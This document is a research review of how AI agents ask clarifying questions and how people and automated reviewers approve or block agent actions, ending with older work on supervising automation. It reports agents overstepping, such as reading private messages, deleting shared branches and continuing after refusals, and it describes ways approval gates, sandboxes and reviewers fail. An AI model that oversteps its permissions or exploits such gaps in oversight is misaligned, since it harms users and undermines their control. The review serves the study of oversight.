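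Supplying missing inputs lost its value more slowly. Gulati and colleagues conclude that it can still help an agent until about halfway through a task, but the evidence for that cut-off is weak. On MCP-Atlas, the success rate was 0.36 when the input came at the halfway point and 0.33 with no clarification, a gap of about one case in 28. On SWE-Bench Pro, supplying the input helped considerably at halfway, but it also helped 90% of the way through. The office jobs add little evidence because agents succeeded in at most 29% of cases even with full instructions.

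In their abstract, Gulati and colleagues also claim that any kind of clarification after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than never asking, but their own figures contradict this. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents did better with late answers than with none for all four kinds of information. On MCP-Atlas, most late results were level with no clarification. Only two were clearly lower, inputs at 90% and context at 70%, and the context result came from just five cases. A late answer may be useless, but the experiment gives little reason to think it usually does harm.

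Late answers do waste work. In the office jobs, the share of earlier actions that an agent with full instructions would not have taken rose from zero when the answer came 10% of the way through the task to 22% when it came at 90%. On MCP-Atlas, the share rose from 38% to 53%. These figures are upper limits on wasted work, since an agent may learn something useful from an unnecessary action.

An agent cannot ask everything at the start, because it may not yet know what is missing. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this with database tasks in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in its instructions when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it could read just the instructions. Exploring usually commits an agent to little, so the inbox assistant could read the supplier list and the old invitations, then ask its questions before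 sending anything.

### When models choose for themselves

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions of office jobs, 100 with each of three models, in which the models could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none, even though the prompt said that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it.

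On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through the task, and Claude 50%. Gulati and colleagues consider this too late for questions about goals, but they base that mostly on the MCP-Atlas results. In the office jobs, the timing of goal information made no reliable difference. GPT-5.2 asked earlier and more often than Claude but succeeded in only 3% of its sessions, compared with Claude's 11%. The models differ in too many ways for this to show that Claude asked better questions.

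The 300 sessions come from an older generation of models. The companies behind all three models have since released newer ones, and Scale Labs, which publishes test results for the company Scale AI, now lists GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

### Scoring needless and missed questions

A test of whether an agent asks when it should has to count both unnecessary questions and questions the agent should have asked but didn't. LHAW and HiL-Bench, both from researchers at Scale AI, do this in different ways, but each starts from tasks that models can mostly do with full instructions, so a failure is more likely to come from missing information than from lack of skill.

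To create the tasks in LHAW, a language model splits a task's instructions into pieces, estimates how important and how guessable each piece is, and removes one or two. Agents then attempt the altered task several times. The missing information was essential if every run fails. If every run succeeds, the agents could work it out without asking. Some tasks fall in between. LHAW has 285 tasks. In a separate comparison of ways to remove information, replacing a fact with a vague phrase such as "the file" could make a task harder for agents than deleting the fact, because they often guessed confidently and carried on.

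Pu and colleagues measure efficiency as the percentage-point gain in success divided by the number of questions. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points from being able to ask. GPT-5.2 gained 0.07 points per question and Claude 0.17, so Claude needed less than half as many questions. But a model can score well on this measure while rarely asking and improving little. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest on the office jobs, at 0.24, though it asked in only 18% of runs and gained less than five points.

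They therefore also had a language model look for specific faults in runs where the agent had asked something. It found needless questions in 38% of GPT-5.2's runs and 8% of Gemini 3 Flash's, and missed questions in 21% and 31% respectively. The figures for missed questions exclude runs in which the agent never asked anything, which are the most obvious cases of asking too little. The most common fault overall was a poorly written question, usually one that combined several questions.

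Pu and colleagues also changed what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about its user. When they described the user as a busy executive, Claude asked 124 questions in 300 runs, and its score for partly completed work rose by 16.7 points. With no description of the user, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points. With a supervisor described as waiting beside it, it asked 266 and gained 25.6. The first 62 extra questions added 6.6 points, and the next 80 added 2.3. Whether those 80 were worth asking depends on how much they bother the user, which Pu and colleagues did not measure.

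HiL-Bench directly penalizes needless questions. It has 300 coding and database tasks, each with three to five *blockers*, gaps that the agent cannot fill by searching or guessing. In one task, the agent must count "quick pit stops" without being told how quick. In another, the question is about schools in northern California, but the schools it names are in the south. A simulated person gives the exact answer if the agent asks about a blocker, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

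The main score, Ask-F1, combines two measures. *Precision* is the share of the agent's questions that are relevant, and *recall* is the share of blockers that it asks about:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five blockers. An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of the blockers has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, so it scores 14.5%. An agent that asks two questions, each resolving a different blocker, scores 57%, but it will still fail the task because a correct solution needs all five resolved. The score measures only how well an agent asks, so an evaluation also needs to report the share of tasks the agent completes.

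With full instructions, the four models in the main test solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 67% to 85% of the coding tasks in at least one of three tries. When they had to ask for missing information, Claude Opus 4.6 did best on both sets, solving 39% of the database tasks and 9% of the coding tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex asked only one question per database task, although the tasks had four blockers on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6, but only about a third were relevant. Claude sometimes recognised a problem but did not ask about it, and submitted an answer despite clear evidence that it was wrong.

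Scores have risen quickly since then. Early in the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led the ranking in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 27.7%. By October, Scale Labs listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7%, Muse Spark 1.3 at 66.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3%. These appear to be shares of tasks solved in at least one of three tries, since Claude's earlier figure matches its result on that measure. If so, the best models now find every blocker in most tasks. The scores do not measure how many needless questions the models ask. Scale AI has also published 200 of the 300 tasks, so developers could have trained on them or on similar ones.

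### Training an agent to ask

Telling a model to ask when it is unsure does not work very well. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) tested this with questions about financial tables, some of them ambiguous. For example, a user might ask for an amount without giving the year when the table lists one for 2018 and another for 2019. A small model that could choose between asking and answering asked for clarification on 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones. After training on example conversations, it gave better answers but never asked for clarification.

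They then used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many responses and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. Their method, CIGAsk, gives separate rewards for the final answer, for choosing when to ask, and for asking well.

The model's timing score rises by 0.3 if it asks about an ambiguous question and falls by 0.3 if it doesn't. The score also falls by 0.3 if the model asks about a clear question. Answering a clear question directly adds nothing, so the model can't get a bonus just by not asking.

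To judge how good a question was, CIGAsk uses a fixed copy of the model that does not change during training. It compares how probable this copy finds the right answer with and without the user's reply:

gain = ln P(right answer, with the reply) − ln P(right answer, without it)

If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is ln 3, or about 1.1. Training multiplies this by 0.3, so the reward for the question is 0.33. A vague question that gets an unhelpful reply receives almost no reward.

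After training, the larger of two models asked the user for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones. This is a large improvement, but clear questions are much more common. If 16% of the test questions were ambiguous, as in the whole dataset, about three in five of the model's requests for clarification were still unnecessary.

Trinh and colleagues used a similar method for longer tasks. They trained Qwen3 32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 120 tasks of each type. The model's reward rose by 0.3 for each relevant question and fell by 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it received a further reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. On new tasks, the trained model asked better questions and solved more of the tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on coding tasks, and vice versa, so what it learned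 was not limited to one kind of task.

With these numbers, finding one more blocker in a task with four earns the model 0.3 for the question and 0.25 for the blocker, or 0.55 in total. The model therefore still gains reward overall if it asks five useless questions before the useful one. A developer whose users dislike questions could raise the penalty for useless ones, though the model might then miss more blockers. Neither method gives a larger reward for asking early. A developer could apply the timing results by reducing the reward for a question as the agent commits more of its work.

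### What simulated users leave out

These tests and training methods use language models to play the user, because thousands of runs with real people would be slow and expensive. The simulated user has the right answer and gives it immediately, no matter how many questions the agent has already asked.

People often take time to answer. If the inbox assistant asks its question after two of 20 invitations but the manager is in a meeting, it can stop, or it can carry on and risk doing the work wrongly. If it carries on with a guess, asking early may be no more useful than asking late, because the benefit depends on when her answer arrives. The assistant would do better to look up addresses and free dates while it waits, since this work is useful whichever type of meeting she chooses.

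People can also give wrong answers, because they misremember something or misunderstand the question. If we assume that a wrong answer always makes the task fail, the MCP-Atlas results for missing goals give a rough estimate of how often the user has to be right for asking to help. When the agent asks 10% of the way through the run, a right answer raises the success rate from 0.40 to 0.78, so the user has to be right more than 51% of the time. At 30%, a right answer raises it only to 0.50, so the user has to be right more than 80% of the time. An agent can therefore rely less on an uncertain user as the task goes on.

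Users' annoyance is harder to simulate. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who played customers in 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative, gave complete information earlier, and objected less often when the agent made a mistake. Agents succeeded more often with them than with people. Language models also rated the conversations more generously than people did. An agent trained with such users may learn to ask more questions than real people will tolerate.

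*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Agents looked better with simulated users than with real people on moderately difficult tasks, but worse on hard ones. Changing the model that played the user altered an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points, which is enough to change the order of closely ranked agents.

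HiL-Bench's simulated person is in some ways less helpful than a real one. It rejects questions that are too broad and answers only one blocker when a question covers two. A colleague would probably answer both, and might mention a third problem the agent had not noticed. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, a 2026 study, examines how the choice of simulated user in training affects an assistant's later work with people. Developers who train an agent with a simulated user would similarly need to check its work with real users, who can be late, mistaken or tired of answering.

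## Approving actions one by one, and the alternatives

Unlike a clarifying question, an *approval prompt* is a request for permission to take an action that the agent has already chosen. When the office manager supervised her inbox assistant for an afternoon, she answered a prompt for every change, and she caught a wrong date and a wrong deletion because she read them all. An agent that writes software can produce hundreds of prompts in a session, and people who face that many tend to stop reading them.

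### How a permission gate works

A *permission gate* is the part of the harness that decides whether a proposed action runs. It works in five steps:

1. The model proposes a tool call, such as deleting a calendar entry.
2. The harness looks for a standing rule that covers the action. The rule says allow, ask or never.
3. If the rule says "ask", the harness pauses the agent and shows the person an approval prompt.
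4. The person allows the action once, allows it and all similar actions in future, or refuses.
5. The harness runs the action and gives the model the result, or tells the model about the refusal.

Products differ in which actions need a person's approval. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a Manual mode in which Claude Code, the company's programming agent, asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In March 2026, OpenAI described a looser preset for its own programming agent, Codex. The agent could read files, edit them and run commands in its working folder without asking, but had to ask before editing files elsewhere or using the network.

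A gate also needs a way to settle conflicts between rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) built a gate that sorts tools by their consequences, such as spending or deleting. If several rules match an action, the strictest one applies. If no rule matches, the gate prompts the person.

Rules fail when the gate does not detect what an action will do. Many gates check only the text of a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can delete a file in many ways, so forbidding the usual deletion command does not prevent deletion. The option to allow similar actions in future can permit too much. In one of the paper's examples, Codex asks to replace a word in a single file, and the user can agree never to be asked about that editing command again, although its next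 use might change any other file.

A refusal can be ambiguous too. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who build software with agents. One had refused several of Codex's requests while fixing a bug. Codex stopped asking but kept working, and the programmer could not tell whether it was still respecting those refusals. If the manager refuses to let her assistant delete a calendar entry, it might move the entry to another calendar, where her colleague would be just as unlikely to find it. Salerno and colleagues want people to be able to say whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach.

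### Why people stop reading prompts

*Habituation* means paying less attention to a signal as it is repeated. Security researchers studied it in web browsers long before AI agents existed. When a browser cannot confirm a site's identity, it shows a warning, and the visitor can turn back or click through. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt published a large field study of browser warnings in 2013. Salerno and colleagues note in their review of this research that people's responses depend on how software presents a warning, and that people can pay less attention to warnings they have seen many times. Studies of Android phones found that people often ignored or misunderstood permission requests.

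Suppose the manager's assistant shows her 200 prompts a day, two of them for actions that are mistakes. If she takes ten seconds to read each prompt properly, she spends 33 minutes a day on them, and for 198 of the 200, reading makes no difference to her answer. She learns to expect a harmless request and clicks "yes" before she has finished reading. The two mistakes appear in the same kind of dialog box as the other actions, so she approves them too. Software makers call this *approval fatigue*.

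Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. By June, 62% of users had reduced the number of prompts they saw, either by using the mode that skips all permission checks or by telling Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer.

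Most prompts concern routine commands, so even an attentive person would approve nearly all of them. A high approval rate therefore doesn't prove that people are careless. But people seem to look harder at a plan than at a single action. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. They may have rejected many of those plans because they preferred another approach, rather than because they saw a danger.

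### How many dangerous commands people stop

To measure how many dangerous actions people catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in a test environment and knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command did no harm because only the prompt's text had changed.

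The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automated reviewer, a model that checks proposed actions in place of a person, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands were stopped by only one of the two, so the rest of the table can be calculated.

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
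| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A person and the reviewer together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the reviewer alone. People refused 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it missed, which were the ones where their help was needed. Six commands are too few to say much about why people refused a smaller share of the missed ones.

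The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate did not change. The testers' decline is consistent with habituation. But they missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on, so repetition explains only part of the problem. Some may not have understood the command or may have been thinking about their coding task.

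These results come from a company testing its own product. Also, the testers were not working on their own projects, so a wrong approval could not destroy anything they cared about. Programmers might read more carefully when a command could erase a month of their own work. The study probably overstates how careless people are in practice, but the error would have to be enormous to account for the whole gap of 75 percentage points.

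Anthropic's analysis of real use has different weaknesses. It covered only sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had already flagged, and a model graded the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. But users had chosen their own mode, and people who approve by hand may do so because their work is riskier.

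### How an automated reviewer decides

Anthropic calls Claude Code's version of automated review *auto mode*. Without consulting the reviewer, the harness lets the agent read and search files, take actions that the user's narrower "allow" rules permit, and edit files inside the project, where the user can inspect the changes later. The reviewer checks the rest, including most shell commands and any changes outside the project folder.

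The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent could not talk the reviewer into a bad decision. The reviewer judges whether the user authorised the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help with the task. In one example, a user asks an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent tries to delete branches on a shared server. The reviewer should block this because the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

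The reviewer works in two stages to limit needless blocks. The first is a quick check that leans towards blocking, and it flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic's staff. The model then reconsiders each flagged action with written reasoning, which reduced wrong blocks to 0.4% of the 10,000 actions.

The second stage also lets more bad actions through. Anthropic tested the reviewer on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. The quick check missed 6.6% of them, and the full process missed 17%. With so few cases, the true figure for the full process could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

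When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person. If it is running where nobody can answer, it stops.

A reviewer like this might have saved the manager's room booking. She had told her assistant to tidy the calendar, and a strict reviewer could have blocked the deletion of a meeting because that instruction did not authorise it. But the reviewer would have had no information that a colleague had booked two rooms, so it would have treated a real duplicate the same way. If she had written "remove any duplicates", the reviewer would probably have allowed the deletion.

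### Overreach in everyday tasks

Yan's August 2026 experiment gives a more favourable picture of approving actions one by one. In it, 113 people who did not work in software each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as replying to a dinner invitation and booking a ride to the airport. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the tasks the person had set. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the person's private messages.

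One group approved or refused every action. A second group had an automated reviewer, which allowed eight actions and referred ten to the person. The third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and opening private information.

| | Approved each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
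|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action, and 14.5 points less than automated review. The difference from automated review was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Standing rules led to fewer prompts but did not reliably save time, because people had to set the rules first.

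The rules blocked so little because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. As a result, 199 of the 245 overreach actions led to prompts, and people approved 133 of them. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Every action in the private-information category was overreach, so "never" would have stopped them all without blocking anything useful, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

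It is less clear why people who had set rules approved more of the prompts they saw. Those who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, so the people who did answer those prompts were more permissive. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the assistant read private messages for 19 of the 35 people with standing rules (54%), including those who chose "never", compared with 35% of those who approved each action. Choosing "ask" may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not test this. People in all three groups said they felt in control.

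Some people in the standing-rules group joined after random assignment had ended, but the results were similar without them. A more important limitation is that nobody had real money or messages at stake. The four categories were also very broad, so someone who wants an assistant to pay for a ride but not a lounge pass has little choice except "ask".

The automated reviewer in this experiment could not block actions. It referred all seven overreach actions to the person, who then approved nearly half of them. If it had blocked every action it was unsure about, it would have stopped all seven, but also three necessary actions, including the ride to the airport. Yan's results for automated review therefore reflect how people answered the reviewer's prompts, and provide little evidence about a reviewer that can block actions itself, like Claude Code's.

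### Why people did better in one study than the other

When people approved each action, they stopped about 60% of overreach in Yan's experiment but under 14% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. Yan's participants answered only 18 prompts, too few to get very used to them. Supervising the assistant was their whole task, while Anthropic's testers were trying to write code. Seven of the 18 prompts involved overreach, so Yan's participants soon had a reason to keep reading, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones.

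The prompts in Yan's experiment, such as "Add $12 travel insurance to your trip", were easier to understand than shell commands, which can be hard to follow even for programmers. Before the day began, Yan also asked everyone whether an assistant should buy extras, post in public or read private messages without being told to. This may have made them more cautious.

The mistakes also differed in kind. A person has to know what a command does to spot that it is dangerous, and a model can often work that out from the text. But she knows better than any model what she asked for and what she would mind, which is what she needs to know to spot overreach. Some overreach is welcome. When people approved each action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm their flight, though they hadn't asked it to. Excluding that action, they blocked 68% of the overreach.

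An assistant could use this difference to decide which actions to ask the manager about. She would be good at answering "Shall I tell the supplier that you can't pay until March?", because only she knows whether she wants to admit it. She would be much worse at checking the commands the assistant uses to move 400 messages into an archive.

### What developers check and what they let through

Survey evidence suggests that programmers who carefully review an agent's code do not necessarily review its actions as carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance.

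The type of action made some difference. Among all the developers, 21% often let agents read passwords or other sensitive files without close review, and 36% often let them access the internet and outside services that way. Developers can still inspect the code after the agent finishes, but some actions leave no trace in it, so a developer who waits until the end to check may never see that the agent deleted a file or copied a password somewhere else.

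Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions unchecked, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could both hear about more problems and click through more prompts. Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, reported more unchecked approvals than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

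Developers who inspected the exact code changes were less likely to approve several risky types of action without checking them, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that seeing the changes gives people something concrete to check, but people who inspect changes may also be more careful in general.

Salerno and colleagues followed their interviews with a survey in the autumn of 2026. Of the 107 people who answered its questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. People could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after finding that the requests were all similar.

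To some extent, people save their attention for the requests that need it. In the same survey, 76.6% said they looked more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra powers, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. This works as long as a dangerous request looks dangerous. Because people check other requests less carefully, a long run of approvals may reflect haste or boredom. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against software that treats repeated approvals as a preference and starts approving similar actions automatically. Yan suggests a safer version, in which the software proposes a narrow rule, such as allowing messages to one person, and the user confirms it.

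Both surveys rely on volunteers describing their own behaviour, and people may not notice how little they read. Zhong and colleagues instead studied 290 public reports of agents mishandling files. The way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, usually to escape the prompts. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision. For example, a prompt may name a program without showing what it will do, so even a user who reads every word has to guess.

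These reports cannot show how often approval fails, because people rarely post about an agent that caused no damage. They also cannot show that closer review would have prevented the damage. Zhong and colleagues found that the model's mistakes contributed to the incidents in 168 reports, and weaknesses in the harness to those in 218. Many incidents had several causes.

### Comparing the alternatives

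In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval as the agent worked, 16 let users limit what the agent could reach, and 14 let users write standing policies. They concluded that no existing method both demands little of the user and gives strong protection.

| Method | What it asks of the person | How it fails |
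|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Read and answer every prompt | She stops reading, or cannot tell what the action will do |
| Approving a plan | Read one plan before the work starts | The plan omits an important detail, or the agent departs from it |
| Sandbox | Decide what the agent can reach | It blocks useful work, or the agent damages something inside it |
| Standing rules | Decide about whole classes of actions in advance | The rules are too broad, or they send most decisions back to her |
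| Automated review with fallback to a person | Answer occasional prompts | The reviewer lacks a fact that only she knows, or mistakes a vague instruction for permission |

Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one, and Anthropic's 39% rejection rate suggests that people take that decision seriously. The plan needs enough detail for them to spot mistakes. If the inbox assistant's plan says only "remove duplicate calendar entries", the manager will probably approve it and lose the second room, but she might notice the problem if the plan lists the entries. The assistant also needs to tell her when the plan changes. A compromise is to confirm the work at a few points along the way. In a study cited by Salerno and colleagues, 48 participants preferred this to a single check at the end.

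A *sandbox* restricts what an agent can reach, such as one folder with no internet connection. While the agent stays inside it, the person has no prompts to answer. According to Anthropic, sandboxes are safe but take a lot of maintenance, because users have to configure each new capability. In reports collected by Zhong and colleagues, sandboxes stopped agents from running tests and building programs. The harness then offered to run the failed command without the sandbox, and repeated offers led some people to turn the sandbox off. A sandbox also doesn't protect the files inside it. It suits an agent that edits documents better than one that has to send messages to real suppliers.

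Standing rules work best when the person can decide in advance. The manager can safely choose "never" for room bookings, since she loses little by handling them herself. For replies to suppliers, she would probably choose "ask", like most of Yan's participants, and would still have to read prompts. The gate also has to classify each action correctly. Yan tested a model that sorted tools by their names and descriptions. Under simulated "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked, and blocked 4% that it should not have. Sending doubtful cases to the person cut the misses to 11% but raised the needless stops and prompts to 7%.

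The permission rules people set also tend to loosen over time. Wang, Li and Tian note that each click on "always allow" gives the agent more freedom, and that products have no systematic way to withdraw it later. Claude Code's auto mode partly addresses this by ignoring any "allow" rule broad enough to let the agent run any code.

Automated review requires the least effort from the person, so it is the easiest method to use for hours at a time, but it also leaves her less aware of what the agent is doing. Per-action approval at least shows her a dangerous command, even if she does not read it. When an automated reviewer wrongly allows one, she may not find out until she notices the damage.

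The methods can be combined. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen them. While the agent works, the system asks the user only about access to sensitive files, because reading a secret can't be undone. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and needed fewer answers from the user.

### Automated review becomes the default

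Claude Code's default changed from per-action approval to automated review within five months. When auto mode appeared in March 2026, it was an option on Team plans that an administrator had to enable, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). By default, users had to approve every file change and shell command. From 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. On 22 October, Anthropic said it would make auto mode the default the following week for new sessions in most of its Claude apps on those plans.

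OpenAI introduced a comparable mode for Codex in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an alternative to frequent human approval and to unrestricted access. When Codex requests an action outside its sandbox, a separate agent, instead of the user, decides whether to allow it. According to the paper, only the reviewer changes, and the sandbox's limits on files and network access stay the same.

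These releases weaken one of Wang, Li and Tian's arguments for keeping people involved. They pointed out that none of the 21 products they reviewed relied on a model to judge whether an action matched the user's intentions, and took this as evidence that companies had found people more reliable. Two of the largest companies now offer something close to such a model. Their other main argument, that an instruction often leaves out facts and preferences only the user knows, still holds.

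Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. With auto mode as the default, they have to recognise a task that involves such changes before it starts and switch to manual approval, because they no longer see the approval prompts that might have reminded them.

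## Supervising a system that runs by itself

When an agent runs without approval prompts, its user becomes a supervisor. The office manager can still stop her inbox assistant halfway through 400 messages, but only if she notices something is wrong. Operators of chemical plants, power stations and aircraft had this job long before AI agents existed, and researchers have spent decades studying why people find it hard.

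### The ironies of automation

Designers often automate a job because they think people do it slowly and unreliably. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) points out that they then leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator of an automatic plant has little to do on a normal day but has to take over when the machine cannot handle something. Bainbridge's central irony is that the operator's contribution may matter more as the control system becomes more advanced.

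Taking over from an automatic system requires skills that fade without practice. When experienced operators change a plant's output, they make few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its new level. Beginners overshoot, and the output swings above and below the target. An expert who has spent months watching an automatic system may control it like a beginner. She also takes over only when something has gone wrong, which is when the job needs more skill than usual.

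Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that automatic plants were relying on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. The office manager can tell when a draft reply will offend a supplier because she answered suppliers herself for years, but a successor who has only watched the assistant may not notice.

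Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Some who ran plants by hand came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant's behavior. A supervisor who has to act within seconds has no time for this preparation.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025), which looks back at Bainbridge's argument, notes that unskilled people assigned to watch a machine and call an expert when it fails would not know what to look for. Bainbridge cites vigilance research from 1950 that found even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Anthropic reported in 2026 that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, though they do not spend all of that time watching.

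Plants use automatic alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without thinking about them. A good control system can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously.

She thought checking a computer's decisions could be an impossible task. A computer can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, so nobody can check each decision as the computer makes it. The supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if a company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why the supervisor's judgement should decide which results to accept.

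Most of Bainbridge's remedies give people practice. Operators could run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or train on a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so the training should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work. Some operators arrange their own practice. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

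### Losing track of what the machine is doing

*Situation awareness* means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. People who supervise a machine often have less of it than people who do the work themselves, so they respond badly when the machine fails. Human-factors researchers call this the *out-of-the-loop performance problem*.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied how automation affects people's awareness of a situation, using a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies rules written by specialists, helped people make decisions. When the expert system failed, people who had been less aware of the situation took longer to decide what to do. They thought awareness had most likely fallen because automation turned people from active into passive users of information. Someone choosing a route has to work out what each piece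 of information means for the choice, but someone watching a computer choose can read the same information without doing so. People lost less awareness when they had more control over the decisions.

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) reports a similar result from simulated combat flying. A computer located and identified targets. In one condition the pilot controlled the release of weapons, while in another the computer did everything. Pilots who controlled the release responded faster on a separate monitoring task. The manager might similarly stay more alert if her assistant sorted the supplier messages but left her to choose which ones to answer.

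Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments of this kind in a 2014 meta-analysis, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it took over more of the four functions described earlier, from acquiring information to carrying out an action, or took over one of them more completely.

Few of the experiments reported effect sizes that could be compared, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by result. They then calculated *Kendall's tau*, which measures how well two rankings agree. A tau of +1 means the result always rose with more automation, −1 means it always fell, and 0 means it had no consistent direction.

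| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tended to help people while it worked and to hurt them when it failed. The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance. These figures measure how consistent a trend was, not its size, so a tau of −0.34 does not mean that performance fell by a third.

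The trade-off was stronger in six experiments that compared systems that only analysed information with systems that also selected an action. Tau was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. Only two of the six experiments measured how people performed after taking over, so the result is weak evidence for an exact boundary. It is still a reason to be careful about letting a machine choose actions when people may have to take over at short notice.

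The individual results also vary a lot. Four of the 11 experiments on situation awareness found no effect of automation. Awareness improved in two others, including *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, where people were more aware when the computer made the choice. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and only three experiments used experts.

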